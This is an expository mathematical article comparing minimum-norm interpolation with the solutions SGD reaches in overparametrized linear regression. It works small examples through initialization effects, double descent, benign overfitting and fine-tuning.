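# Minimum-norm interpolation and the solutions SGD finds: how they differ and what the difference costs in test error

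## Linear models with more parameters than data points

Linear regression predicts a number by multiplying each entry of an input by a weight and adding up the products. Fitting the model means choosing weights whose predictions match a set of training examples. Textbooks advise having many more examples than weights, but neural networks often have more adjustable parameters than training examples, fit the training data exactly or nearly so, and still predict well on new data.

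The simplest case is a linear model with more weights than examples, where infinitely many choices of weights fit the training data perfectly. Their predictions can differ greatly on other inputs, so the test error depends on which choice the training method returns. Theorists have mostly studied the exact fit whose weights have the smallest norm. Practitioners use the weights found by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which updates them using one example or a small batch at a time. The two solutions are often the same, but when they differ, either can have the lower test error.

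### Exact fits and the smallest one

Take $n$ training examples. Example $i$ has an input vector $x_i$ with $d$ entries and a label

$$y_i = x_i^\top w^* + \xi_i,$$

where $w^*$ holds the true weights and $\xi_i$ is random noise with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. Stack the inputs as the rows of an $n \times d$ matrix $X$ and the labels in a vector $y$. An interpolating solution is a weight vector $w$ with $Xw = y$, noise included. If $d > n$ and no training input is a combination of the others, these are $n$ equations in $d$ unknowns, and their solutions form a flat set of dimension $d - n$.

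The smallest case has one example and two weights. Let the input be $(1,1)$ and the label 2. A weight vector fits exactly whenever $w_1 + w_2 = 2$, so $(1,1)$, $(2,0)$, $(3,-1)$ and $(-50,52)$ all do. Their Euclidean norms (the square root of the sum of squared entries) are about 1.4, 2, 3.2 and 72. The point $(1,1)$ lies closest to the origin of all points on the line, which makes it the minimum-norm solution. For general data the formula is

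$$w_{MN} = X^\top (XX^\top)^{-1} y.$$

Here $XX^\top$ is just the number 2, and the formula gives $(1,1) \times \tfrac12 \times 2 = (1,1)$.

Two sets of directions explain why this solution is special. The row space contains every combination of the training inputs; in the example it is the line through the origin and $(1,1)$. The null space contains every vector orthogonal to all the training inputs, here the multiples of $(1,-1)$. Adding a null-space vector $v$ to the weights changes no training prediction, so every exact fit has the form $w_{MN} + v$. The two parts meet at a right angle, which gives

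$$\|w_{MN} + v\|^2 = \|w_{MN}\|^2 + \|v\|^2.$$

Any null-space component therefore only adds length. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) describes the minimum-norm solution as the single point where the set of exact fits meets the row space. The matrix $P = X^\top (XX^\top)^{-1} X$ projects onto the row space, keeping the row-space part of a vector and removing the rest. It maps $(2,0)$ and every other exact fit to $(1,1)$.

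### Excess risk

The risk of $w$ is its mean squared error on a fresh example, $R(w) = \mathbb{E}(x^\top w - y)^2$. Even the true weights have risk $\sigma^2$, because nobody can predict the noise. What matters for comparing methods is the excess risk, the amount above that floor. Write $\Sigma = \mathbb{E}[xx^\top]$ for the covariance matrix of the inputs, taking their mean to be zero. Then

$$\mathcal{E}(w) = R(w) - R(w^*) = (w - w^*)^\top \Sigma\, (w - w^*),$$

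which is the form that Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Comparisons in Linear Regression*, use to compare training methods. It is a squared distance from $w^*$ weighted by $\Sigma$. The eigenvalues of $\Sigma$ in decreasing order, $\lambda_1 \ge \lambda_2 \ge \dots$, make up the covariance spectrum, and an error of size $e$ along the $i$-th eigenvector costs $\lambda_i e^2$. Mistakes in directions where inputs hardly vary are cheap.

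In the two-weight example, suppose each input entry is independently $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, so $\Sigma$ is the identity matrix. Suppose also that $w^* = (1,1)$ and the label 2 has no noise. The exact fit $(2,0)$ predicts correctly on the inputs $(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$ and is off by 2 on the other two, so its average squared error is 2. The exact fit $(-50,52)$ has an average squared error of 5,202. Hardt and Recht (2021) note in *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions* that if $d$ exceeds $n + m$, some weights fit all $n$ training labels and also match arbitrary random labels on $m$ test points, so zero training error alone does not guarantee low test error.

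### Random features

A model can be linear in its weights and still draw curved functions of its input. The random-feature model does this with the formula

$$f(x; a) = \sum_{k=1}^{N} a_k\, \varphi(\langle v_k, x \rangle).$$

The vectors $v_1, \dots, v_N$ are drawn at random and then fixed, $\varphi$ is a simple non-linear function, and training adjusts only the coefficients $a_k$. *Overparametrized models* (Montanari, 2025) presents this as a two-layer neural network with a frozen first layer. Replacing each input $x$ with the $N$ values $\varphi(\langle v_k, x\rangle)$ turns the problem into ordinary linear regression with $N$ parameters instead of $d$. The experimenter can then choose the number of trained parameters without changing the data.

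In some settings, the weights of a very wide neural network barely move during training, and a first-order expansion around the starting weights describes the network well. The network is then close to a linear model. *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* (Hastie, Montanari and colleagues, 2019) uses this link to justify studying linear models.

### Gradient descent and SGD

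Gradient descent starts from some $w_0$ and repeatedly moves the weights in the direction that reduces the training error fastest:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \frac{\eta}{n} X^\top (X w_t - y).$$

The vector $Xw_t - y$ lists the current errors on all $n$ examples, and the step size $\eta$ sets how far each update goes. Gradient flow is the limit of very small steps. SGD picks a single example $i$ and uses only its error:

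$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\,(x_i^\top w_t - y_i)\, x_i.$$

If $i$ is random, the average SGD step equals the gradient descent step; the deviation from that average is the gradient noise.

With only one training example, the two methods are identical, so the effect of the step size is easy to see. In the two-weight example, starting from $(0,0)$ with $\eta = \tfrac14$, the weights go to $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$, then $(\tfrac34,\tfrac34)$, then $(\tfrac78,\tfrac78)$, and converge to $(1,1)$. Each update multiplies the error by $1 - \eta\|x\|^2$, which is $1 - 2\eta$ here. A step size of $\tfrac12$ therefore reaches $(1,1)$ in one update. With a step size of 1, the weights alternate between $(2,2)$ and $(0,0)$ forever, and with any larger step size they diverge.

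An epoch is one full sweep through the training set. Multi-pass SGD runs for many epochs, usually in shuffled order, while one-pass SGD uses each example once and stops after $n$ updates. The two procedures minimise different things. When SGD first uses an example, that example is independent of the current weights, so the average of $(x_i^\top w_t - y_i)\,x_i$ over possible examples is $\Sigma(w_t - w^*)$, which points along the gradient of the population risk. Hardt and Recht therefore treat a single pass as a method for minimising population risk. On later passes the weights already depend on the example, and SGD descends the training error instead.

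One pass of SGD usually ends before the model fits the data exactly. With more parameters than examples, repeated passes at a suitable constant step size converge to an exact fit, because the updates shrink to zero as the error on each example does. *Fit without fear* (Belkin, 2021) contrasts this with models that have too few parameters, where SGD at a constant step size does not converge.

Some procedures return the mean of the visited weight vectors instead of the last one. Iterate averaging cancels oscillation, so the run that alternates between $(0,0)$ and $(2,2)$ has mean $(1,1)$. But the mean also includes the early, poorly fitted iterates. In the run with $\eta = \tfrac14$, the mean of the first four points is about $(0.53, 0.53)$, although the fourth is already at $(\tfrac78,\tfrac78)$. A common remedy is to average only the later part of the run.

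### Why theorists study the minimum-norm solution

The interpolator with the smallest Euclidean norm is attractive to study partly because it has an explicit formula, $X^\top(XX^\top)^{-1}y$, which turns questions about its test error into questions about random matrices. Many proof techniques depend on that formula. *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (Barzilai and Shamir, 2026) cites the lack of such a formula as one reason why exact fits that minimise other norms are much harder to analyse.

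The other reason is that the formula gives a solution that training can reach. Gradient descent started at zero, with a small enough step size, converges to $w_{MN}$, because every update is a combination of training inputs, so the weights stay in the row space. The same holds for multi-pass SGD, as *The Benefits of Implicit Regularization from SGD in Least Squares Problems* (2021) notes. The result is specific to these methods. Barzilai and Shamir point out that Adam, a popular optimiser that rescales each weight's update, in various regimes instead selects the exact fit whose largest entry is smallest.

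The minimum-norm solution is also the limit, as $\lambda \to 0$, of ridge regression, which minimises the mean squared training error plus a penalty $\lambda\|w\|^2$. In the two-weight example, ridge regression returns $\frac{2}{2+\lambda}$ for both weights, which tends to 1 as $\lambda \to 0$. Setting $\lambda = 2$ gives $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$, the same point that gradient descent with $\eta = \tfrac14$ reaches after one step. Stopping early can therefore have the same effect as a penalty. Effective regularisation is the number that plays the role of $\lambda$ in a method without an explicit penalty. For one-pass SGD it is roughly $1/(\eta T)$, where $T$ is the number of steps.

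### Double descent

*Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (Belkin, Hsu and colleagues, 2018) plots test error against the number of parameters and shows a curve that falls, rises to a peak, and falls again, which it names double descent. The peak is at the interpolation threshold, where the number of trained parameters equals the number of data points. In one experiment, this was 10,000 random features for 10,000 handwritten digits. Hastie and colleagues proved that the minimum-norm solution of plain least squares also shows double descent, with a risk that diverges as $d/n$ approaches 1.

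Noise causes the peak in test error near the interpolation threshold, where the number of parameters equals the number of data points. Suppose one example has a single input entry of 0.1 and a label that is off by 0.2. The model's one weight must shift by 2 to fit the error. If the input has 99 further entries of size 1, the minimum-norm solution spreads the correction over all 100 weights, and the total shift has norm 0.02. More parameters also add error, because the row space covers a smaller share of the $d$ dimensions and $w_{MN}$ misses more of $w^*$. When all directions have equal variance and the model can represent the true function, Hastie and colleagues find that risk is lowest below the threshold. If $w^*$ lines up with the leading eigenvectors of $\Sigma$, the risk can keep falling as parameters are added.

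Hardt and Recht caution that not every model follows this curve; many show one steady descent, and some show several bumps. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) describes rigorous results for linear, random-feature and kernel models but notes that a complete theory remains elusive.

### Benign overfitting

Sometimes an exact fit to noisy labels does almost no harm. Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, worked out when the minimum-norm solution predicts nearly as well as the best possible weights. They found that the directions unimportant for prediction must far outnumber the examples. Barzilai and Shamir divide the coordinates into a small signal block $S$ and a large block of $|N|$ coordinates that soak up the noise, each with the same small variance $s^2$. If $w^*$ lives on the signal block, the excess risk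 goes to zero when $|S| \ll n$ and

$$s^2 |N| \ll n \ll |N|.$$

The right-hand inequality ensures that there are enough coordinates for the noise to spread over, and the left-hand one keeps the total variance of those coordinates low so that they do not also absorb the signal.

Suppose ten coordinates have variance 1, a million have variance 0.00001, and there are 1,000 examples. The small coordinates have total variance 10, and dividing by $n$ gives an effective regularisation of 0.01 without an added penalty. For these values, the risk bounds that Wu and colleagues collect imply that fitting the noise adds about 1.1% of the noise variance to the test error, up to a constant factor. With most spectra, fitting the noise increases test error more. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (Lavie, Levi and Kahn, 2026) distinguishes benign overfitting from tempered overfitting, which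 raises test error by a clear but limited amount, and catastrophic overfitting, which occurs at the double-descent peak and makes predictions wrong almost everywhere.

### The gap

The two-weight example shows most of the reasons SGD can miss the minimum-norm solution. A run that starts at $(2,0)$ already has zero training error, so it never moves. A run that starts from zero and stops after two steps of size $\tfrac14$ ends at $(\tfrac34,\tfrac34)$, short of an exact fit. Using each data point once is an extreme case of early stopping, and with one data point it allows only one update. Gradient noise requires at least two data points. Each update then corrects the error on one point and may increase the error on another, so the weights at any finite time depend on the order in which the points were used.

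Write $w_{SGD}$ for the weights that SGD returns. The gap is

$$\mathcal{E}(w_{SGD}) - \mathcal{E}(w_{MN}),$$

the excess risk of the SGD solution minus that of the minimum-norm solution. A positive gap means that SGD did worse, a negative one that it did better.

The gap between SGD's excess risk and that of the minimum-norm solution can be positive or negative on the same training data. For example, with $\Sigma$ equal to the identity and a single training input $(1,1)$ with label 2, one pass of SGD from zero with $\eta = \tfrac14$ returns $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$, while the minimum-norm solution is $(1,1)$. If the true weights are $(1,1)$ and the label is noiseless, the minimum-norm solution has zero excess risk and SGD has $\tfrac12$, so the gap is $+\tfrac12$. If the true weights are $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$ and noise raised the label from 1 to 2, SGD has zero excess risk and the gap is $-\tfrac12$.

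In larger problems, too, neither method is always better. Wu and colleagues compared one-pass SGD with gradient descent stopped at the best time, and found that each is worse than the other on some problems, by a factor that grows as a power of $n$. Gradient descent started from zero converges to the minimum-norm solution if it isn't stopped, so wherever SGD beats gradient descent with the best stopping time, it also beats the minimum-norm solution.

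## Training to zero error from a non-zero start

Gradient descent and SGD find the minimum-norm solution if they start from zero weights. Practitioners often start from random weights or reuse weights from an earlier task instead. These runs can still fit the training data exactly, but they usually reach a different solution, which can be derived in a few lines of algebra.

### The end point

Write $w_0$ for the starting weights. Each step of gradient descent, $-\frac{\eta}{n}X^\top(Xw_t-y)$, is a combination of training inputs, so it lies in the row space wherever the run started. The matrix $I-P$ removes the row-space part of a vector and keeps the null-space part. Multiplying a step by it gives zero, and therefore

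$$(I-P)\,w_t = (I-P)\,w_0 \quad \text{for every } t.$$

Training never changes the null-space part of the weights. *Neural Network Approximation* (2020) calls gradient descent "greedy" for this reason.

Now suppose the run reaches zero training error at weights $w_\infty$, so that $Xw_\infty = y$. The row-space part of these weights is

$$P w_\infty = X^\top (XX^\top)^{-1} X w_\infty = X^\top (XX^\top)^{-1} y = w_{MN}.$$

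Nothing in this line depends on how the run got there. As Chatterji and Long (2023), in *Deep Linear Networks can Benignly Overfit when Shallow Ones Do*, point out, every exact fit has the minimum-norm solution as its row-space part. Adding the two parts gives the limit formula:

$$w_\infty = w_{MN} + (I-P)\,w_0.$$

The run ends at the exact fit closest to its starting point $w_0$. Any exact fit is $w_{MN}+v$ with $v$ in the null space, and its squared distance from $w_0$ is $\|w_{MN}-Pw_0\|^2 + \|v-(I-P)w_0\|^2$. Only the second term depends on $v$, and it is zero when $v=(I-P)w_0$. If the run starts at the origin, the closest exact fit is the minimum-norm solution.

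In the example with one training input $(1,1)$ and label 2, if training starts at $(1,0)$, the starting point has a row-space part $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$ and a null-space part $(\tfrac12,-\tfrac12)$. With a step size of $\tfrac14$, the weights move to $(1.25, 0.25)$, then $(1.375, 0.375)$, and converge to $(1.5, 0.5)$. The difference between the two weights stays at 1 throughout. The formula gives the same limit, $(1,1)+(\tfrac12,-\tfrac12)$.

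### SGD and the order of the examples

Each SGD step, $-\eta\,(x_i^\top w_t - y_i)\,x_i$, is a multiple of one training input, so it also lies in the row space and the same proof applies. The order of the examples affects the path and the speed, but not the end point.

With two or more examples, the order in which SGD uses them can change its path without changing the solution it reaches. Let the inputs be $(1,1,0)$ and $(0,1,1)$, both with label 2, and start at $(1,0,0)$ with a step size of $\tfrac12$. If SGD uses the second example first, the weights go straight to $(1,1,1)$, which fits both examples. If it uses the first example first, they go to $(1.5, 0.5, 0)$, then $(1.5, 1.25, 0.75)$, and converge to $(1,1,1)$ over further passes. In both runs $w_1-w_2+w_3$ stays at 1, because $(1,-1,1)$ is orthogonal to both inputs. Neither run reaches the minimum-norm solution, $(\tfrac23,\tfrac43,\tfrac23)$,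 where $w_1-w_2+w_3$ is 0.

The argument only requires each update to be a linear combination of training inputs. Mini-batches, changing step sizes and momentum (which adds a fraction of the previous update to the current one) preserve this property, but Adam does not because it rescales each weight separately.

### How large the steps can be

The limit formula assumes that the run reaches zero training error, which requires small enough steps. For gradient descent, let $s_1$ be the largest eigenvalue of $X^\top X/n$. Each step multiplies the error along an eigenvector with eigenvalue $s_j$ by $1-\eta s_j$, and this factor is below 1 in size for every non-zero eigenvalue exactly when

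$$0 < \eta < \frac{2}{s_1}.$$

Stark and Steinberger (2025) give this condition and the limit formula in *Implicit vs. explicit regularization for high-dimensional gradient descent*. For the single input $(1,1)$, $s_1$ is 2, so that example stops converging at a step size of 1.

SGD needs a condition on single examples. Let $\bar w$ be any exact fit and let $r = x_i^\top w_t - y_i$ be the current error on the example in use. Expanding the square gives

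$$\|w_{t+1}-\bar w\|^2 = \|w_t-\bar w\|^2 - \eta\,(2-\eta\|x_i\|^2)\,r^2.$$

If $\eta < 2/\|x_i\|^2$ for every example, each step on an example with non-zero error moves the weights closer to every exact fit. The step reduces the squared distance by at least a fixed multiple of the squared error. Since the squared distance cannot go below zero, the squared errors along the run have a finite sum and so shrink to zero. If SGD keeps revisiting every example, the weights converge to the exact fit given by the formula above.

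### What the start costs in test error

Stark and Steinberger remark that the null-space component "does not influence predictive performance". This is correct if the training inputs span all $d$ dimensions, since the null space then contains only zero, or if the training objective includes a ridge penalty, which shrinks the component to zero. With more parameters than examples and no penalty, the remark conflicts with the limit they derive. In the two-weight example, the run from $(1,0)$ ends at weights that predict 1 for the input $(1,-1)$, while the minimum-norm solution predicts 0.

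To get the cost in general, substitute $y = Xw^*+\xi$ into the limit formula:

$$w_\infty - w^* = (I-P)(w_0-w^*) + X^\top(XX^\top)^{-1}\xi.$$

The first term is the part of the start's error that the training data cannot correct. The second is the effect of fitting the noise, and it does not depend on the start. Chatterji and Long point out that the noise adds the same amount to the test error of every exact fit whose null-space part does not depend on the noise, including the minimum-norm fit. The start can therefore change the test error only through its component in directions that the training inputs do not span.

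Suppose that the starting weights are independent of the data, with mean zero and variance $s^2$ each. In the excess risk, the terms linear in $w_0$ average to zero, and the quadratic term remains:

$$\text{average gap} = \mathbb{E}\left[w_0^\top (I-P)\,\Sigma\,(I-P)\,w_0\right] = s^2\,\mathrm{tr}\big((I-P)\Sigma\big).$$

The last step uses $(I-P)^2 = I-P$. The trace is the total input variance outside the row space. It is never negative, so on average a random start does no better than a start at zero, whatever the labels and the true weights are.

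### A worked case with 1,000 weights

Exact numbers are available when the inputs are isotropic Gaussian, meaning they vary equally in all directions ($\Sigma = I$). This example uses $d=1000$ weights, $n=500$ examples, $\|w^*\|^2=1$ and noise variance $\sigma^2=0.25$.

The minimum-norm solution misses the null-space part of $w^*$. The row space is a random 500-dimensional subspace, so by symmetry the average of the projection $P$ onto it is a multiple of the identity. The trace of $P$ is $n$, so that average is $(n/d)\,I$. Geometrically, a random $n$-dimensional subspace captures on average a fraction $n/d$ of the squared length of any fixed vector (Zhao). The missing part of $w^*$ therefore contributes $1-n/d$, or 0.5, to the test error on average.

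The noise shifts the solution by $X^\top(XX^\top)^{-1}\xi$, whose average squared length is $\sigma^2\,\mathrm{tr}\,(XX^\top)^{-1}$. For Gaussian inputs this trace averages $n/(d-n-1)$. Together,

$$\mathbb{E}\,\mathcal{E}(w_{MN}) = \Big(1-\frac{n}{d}\Big)\|w^*\|^2 + \frac{\sigma^2 n}{d-n-1},$$

which Kim, Kim and Park (2025), in *Transfer Learning for Benign Overfitting in High-Dimensional Linear Regression*, state as part of a larger theorem. Here it is $0.5+0.25=0.75$.

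A random start with expected squared norm $c$ has variance $s^2=c/d$ per weight. The trace of $I-P$ is $d-n$, so the start adds $s^2(d-n)=c\,(1-n/d)$ in expectation, which is $c/2$ when $d=2n$.

| Expected squared norm $c$ of the start | Added excess risk | Total excess risk | Increase over minimum norm | Chance that one Gaussian start lowers the risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.755 | 0.7% | about 13% |
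| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.80 | 7% | about 0.03% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.25 | 67% | practically zero |

A model that always predicts zero has an excess risk of $\|w^*\|^2=1$. If the initial weight vector has the same norm as $w^*$, the trained model therefore does worse than always predicting zero, even though it fits all 500 examples perfectly.

The last column concerns the chance that a single random start points towards the missing part of $w^*$. This alignment reduces test error by an amount linear in the length of the start, but the start also adds error quadratic in its length. The alignment therefore matters only for very small starts, where the possible reduction is small.

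The extra test error from a non-zero start also depends on the amount of data. With 900 examples instead of 500, a start with $c=1$ adds only 0.1, because the row space covers 90% of the directions, but the noise term rises from 0.25 to about 2.3. Close to the interpolation threshold, the choice of start adds little test error compared with the noise.

For 500 examples, the largest eigenvalue of $X^\top X/n$ is in theory about 5.8 and the smallest non-zero one about 0.17, so gradient descent converges for step sizes below about 0.34. With a step size of $\tfrac13$, about 120 steps reduce the slowest-shrinking part of the training error a thousandfold. SGD on single examples needs a step size a little under 0.002, because each input has a squared length of roughly 1,000.

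### The cost as the uncertainty of a Gaussian process

The trace formula has a second interpretation, which is easier to picture for models that use features $\varphi(x)$ in place of $x$. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions whose values at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. Its kernel gives the covariance between the function's values at two inputs. If the starting weights are Gaussian with variance $s^2$, the starting function $w_0^\top\varphi(x)$ is a draw from a Gaussian process with kernel $s^2k$, where $k(x,x')=\varphi(x)^\top\varphi(x')$.

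Now condition the process on the values at the $n$ training inputs, without allowing for noise. Let $K$ be the matrix of kernel values between training inputs, and $k_x$ the vector of kernel values between $x$ and the training inputs. The standard formula for the remaining variance at a new input $x$ is

$$s^2\big(k(x,x) - k_x^\top K^{-1} k_x\big) = s^2\,\varphi(x)^\top (I-P)\,\varphi(x).$$

Averaging the right-hand side over test inputs gives $s^2\,\mathrm{tr}((I-P)\Sigma)$, where $\Sigma$ now denotes $\mathbb{E}[\varphi(x)\varphi(x)^\top]$. A random start therefore adds, on average, the process's average posterior variance to the test error. The trained function is itself a random draw from the posterior, and the minimum-norm solution is the posterior mean.

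The non-zero start therefore adds no error at the training inputs and little wherever the training data nearly determine the prediction. In the two-weight example, the remaining variance is zero at the inputs $(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$ and $2s^2$ at $(1,-1)$ and $(-1,1)$.

The excess risk from a non-zero start depends strongly on the covariance spectrum. In the benign-overfitting example with ten large directions and a million small ones, the 1,000 training examples determine the large directions to within about 1% of their variance but leave the small ones almost entirely undetermined. The trace of the covariance over the null space is therefore about 10.1. A start with $c=1$ has a variance of about one millionth per weight, so it adds roughly 0.00001 to the excess risk, against 0.5 in the isotropic case. A null-space vector of the same length that points in the worst direction would add about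 a thousand times more, but a random one almost never does.

### Frozen directions, from 1990 to 2026

The cost of a random start is an old result. In 1990 Krogh and Hertz, in *Dynamics of Generalization in Linear Perceptrons*, solved the training dynamics of a linear unit that learns to copy a "teacher" with fixed weights from random $\pm1$ inputs. Without noise, and with the teacher's weights scaled so that the untrained model has an error of 1, they found a final error of

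$$(1+w_0^2)\Big(1-\frac{n}{d}\Big)$$

for fewer examples than weights, where $w_0^2$ stands for the variance of the starting weights relative to the teacher's. They traced the excess to the part of the initial weights orthogonal to all training patterns. Setting $w_0^2=1$ and $n/d=0.5$ gives an increase of 0.5, the same as in the table.

In the same paper, Krogh and Hertz described weight decay as a remedy. It shrinks all weights by a small fraction at every step, as a ridge penalty does under gradient descent. The null-space part of the initial weights then decays as $e^{-\lambda t}$, and the excess error it caused disappears with it. A year later, in *A Simple Weight Decay Can Improve Generalization*, Krogh and Hertz (1991) added that an infinitesimal decay selects the exact fit with the smallest norm. They call this solution optimal on average, which is right for a teacher whose weights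 favour no direction. They also trained a network with about 8,400 weights on NetTalk, which involves predicting the pronunciation of English words, and a decay of 0.00008 lowered the test error.

Weight decay shrinks the null-space part slowly. In the case with 1,000 weights, gradient descent with step size $\tfrac13$ fits the data closely in about 120 steps, but a decay of $\lambda=0.001$ takes about 20,700 steps to shrink the null-space part a thousandfold. A stronger decay works faster but pulls the solution away from an exact fit.

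*High-dimensional dynamics of generalization error in neural networks* (Advani and Saxe, 2017) derives the test error throughout gradient flow for the teacher model with label noise. The weight component along each eigenvector of the training inputs' correlation matrix evolves independently, at a rate proportional to the eigenvalue. Along an eigenvector with eigenvalue $\lambda_i$, the initial weights' contribution to the test error decays as $e^{-2\lambda_i t/\tau}$, where $\tau$ is the time scale. With $n$ examples and $d > n$ weights, a fraction $1-n/d$ of the eigenvalues are exactly zero. Advani and Saxe call the corresponding directions the frozen subspace because the weights there keep their initial values however long training lasts.

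They then asked how much the initial weights matter if training stops at the best time. They approximated stopping at that time by using the best ridge penalty, which came within 3% of it in their comparison, and assumed the noise was weak. They found three regimes. Let $S$ be the variance of the teacher's weights plus that of the initial weights, and $\sigma^2$ the noise variance. The example errors below use a teacher variance of 1 and $\sigma=0.1$, and include the noise in the test labels.

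| Examples per weight, $n/d$ | Test error, approximately | Example: start at zero | Example: start with variance 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 1 (example: 0.5) | $S(1-n/d)+\sigma^2$ | 0.51 | 2.01 |
| 1 | $\sqrt{S}\,\sigma+\sigma^2$ | 0.11 | 0.21 |
| above 1 (example: 2) | $\sigma^2\,\dfrac{n/d}{n/d-1}$ | 0.02 | 0.02 |

With fewer training examples than parameters, the test error at the best stopping time grows linearly with the variance of the starting weights, as it does when training to zero error. When the two numbers are equal, training can change the weights in almost every direction, but in some directions the inputs vary so little that the best stopping time comes before training has removed the effect of the starting weights. With more examples than parameters, the starting weights have no effect on the error. Advani and Saxe conclude that small initial weights are critical when data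 are scarce relative to the size of the model.

*Minnorm training* (Bansal, Advani and colleagues, 2018) extended this beyond one layer of weights. It replaced the usual objective with making the weights as small as possible while fitting every example exactly. In deep linear networks (several layers with no non-linear function between them), this method removed the initial weights from the frozen directions. On handwritten digits, it reached better test accuracy than SGD in similar time.

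Chatterji and Long analysed deep linear networks trained on noisy labels. Training leaves the null-space part of the first layer's weights unchanged, as it does in a single-layer model, but the other layers can rescale that part's effect on the output. Their bound on the added risk shrinks to zero as the variance of the first layer's starting weights does. In simulations with three layers and 100 examples, the excess risk rose with the starting scale of either the first or the last layer, and random starts did not help. In networks with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through, the risk rose with the starting scale of the first layer but not noticeably with that of the last.

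With ReLU units the limit formula can fail, even when the starting weights are tiny. *How Does the ReLU Activation Affect the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent* (2026) simulates a single ReLU unit with 50 weights and 10 training examples, starting from weights with a variance of two millionths. Each run ended at the minimum-norm fit of some subset of the examples, with any negative labels in it set to zero, and different starts led to different subsets. A ReLU unit gets no gradient from an example while its output there is zero, so the start influences which examples it ever fits. This doesn't happen in a linear model, because every example with an error contributes to the gradient. With many more weights than examples, the ReLU unit fits all the examples with positive labels, whatever the start.

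### When the gap is zero or negative

The gap is exactly zero for any starting point in the row space. Belkin notes that zero is the only point in the row space of every data set. In the two-weight example, starting from either $(0,0)$ or $(3,3)$ leads to $(1,1)$.

Training in stages can also reach the minimum-norm solution. Suppose someone trains from zero on 250 examples until the error reaches zero, then adds 250 more and continues on all 500. The weights after the first stage are a linear combination of the first 250 inputs, which are still in the training set, so the second stage ends at the minimum-norm solution for all 500 examples. This does not generally hold if the second stage uses only the new examples, because the old weights usually lie partly outside the row space of the new inputs, and training does not change that part.

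Survival can be an advantage. Averaged over the label noise, the gap for a fixed start is

$$(w_0-w^*)^\top(I-P)\,\Sigma\,(I-P)(w_0-w^*) \;-\; w^{*\top}(I-P)\,\Sigma\,(I-P)\,w^*.$$

For isotropic Gaussian inputs the average over data sets is

$$\Big(1-\frac{n}{d}\Big)\big(\|w_0-w^*\|^2-\|w^*\|^2\big).$$

Starting from $w_0$ gives lower excess risk than starting from zero exactly when $w_0$ is closer to the true weights $w^*$ than the origin is. If $\|w_0-w^*\|^2=0.2$ in the case with 1,000 weights, the gap is $-0.4$ and the excess risk drops from 0.75 to 0.35. The resulting exact fit usually has a larger norm than $w_{MN}$ and still predicts better. Minimum norm is a sensible choice when nothing is known about $w^*$. The standard case where something is known is fine-tuning, in which a model trained on one task continues training on another.

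Kim and colleagues study fine-tuning in this linear form. They compute the minimum-norm solution on $m$ examples from a source task whose true weights are $w^*+\delta$, and then move to the closest exact fit on the target data. That is the end point of gradient descent from the pretrained weights. The pretrained weights carry noise from the source task, and part of that noise reaches the final model. Assuming isotropic Gaussian inputs and source noise of variance $\sigma^2$, fine-tuning beats the minimum-norm solution on average if and only if

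$$\frac{\|w^*\|^2-\|\delta\|^2}{\sigma^2} > \frac{d}{d-m-1}.$$

In the same problem, with 500 source examples and the same noise variance of 0.25, the right-hand side is about 2, so fine-tuning helps if $\|\delta\|^2$ is below about 0.5. With $\|\delta\|^2=0.2$, the excess risk is about 0.68 instead of 0.75, a gap of $-0.07$. With $\|\delta\|^2=0.6$, the excess risk is 0.78 and the gap is positive.

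More source data do not always help, because the minimum-norm solution on the source task also becomes noisier as $m$ approaches $d$. For $\|\delta\|^2=0.2$, the best number of source examples is about 440. This limit arises because pretraining uses fewer examples than weights. Ordinary least squares on 100,000 source examples would recover $w^*+\delta$ almost perfectly, and the gap would be close to $-0.4$.

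Kim and colleagues also ran simulations with 300 to 1,000 weights, 50 repetitions per setting and as few as 25 target examples. Fine-tuning beat the minimum-norm solution fitted to the target data alone, even when $\|\delta\|^2$ was 60% of $\|w^*\|^2$. When the source inputs also had a different covariance matrix from the target inputs, one of the three sources made predictions worse. Nobody can check the condition directly because $w^*$ is unknown, so their method splits the target data into five parts, fine-tunes from each source on four of them, and measures the error on the fifth. It keeps only the sources whose error is low enough compared with training from zero.

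## Other solutions with a norm close to the smallest

Starting from non-zero weights is only one reason training can end at an exact fit other than the minimum-norm solution. Optimisers that rescale each weight's update, such as Adam, usually don't reach it either, and for many methods there is no known formula for the end point. The norm of the final weights is easy to measure, though, so it is useful to know how much higher the test error can be when that norm is only slightly above the minimum.

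Every exact fit is $w_{MN}+v$ with $v$ in the null space, and the squared lengths add. An exact fit whose norm is $\alpha$ times the minimum therefore has

$$\|v\|^2 = (\alpha^2-1)\,\|w_{MN}\|^2.$$

If a solution's norm is 10% above the minimum, $v$ is about 46% as long as $w_{MN}$. A $v$ of that length can increase test error a lot, depending on its direction.

### The junk-features model

Zhou, Sutherland and Srebro (2020), in *On Uniform Convergence and Low-Norm Interpolation Learning*, worked out the answer for Gaussian inputs with two kinds of coordinates. A few signal coordinates have variance 1 and determine the label, apart from noise. A very large number $d_J$ of "junk" coordinates each have variance $\lambda/d_J$, so their total variance is $\lambda$ however many there are. The analysis lets $d_J$ go to infinity first and then $n$, with $\lambda$ growing more slowly than $n$.

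The benign-overfitting example with 1,000 training examples fits this description. It has ten signal coordinates and a million junk coordinates of variance 0.00001, so $\lambda=10$. Suppose that the noise variance $\sigma^2$ and the squared norm of $w^*$ are both 1.

The minimum-norm formula depends on the matrix $XX^\top$ of inner products between training inputs. The junk part of an input has an inner product of about 10 with itself, but only about 0.01 in size with the junk part of another input. The junk coordinates therefore add roughly $\lambda I$ to the matrix. Writing $X_S$ for the signal columns of $X$, the signal weights of the minimum-norm solution become

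$$X_S^\top (X_S X_S^\top + \lambda I)^{-1} y.$$

This is ridge regression on the signal coordinates alone, with a penalty coefficient of $\lambda/n = 0.01$ relative to the mean squared error. It shrinks the signal weights by about 1%.

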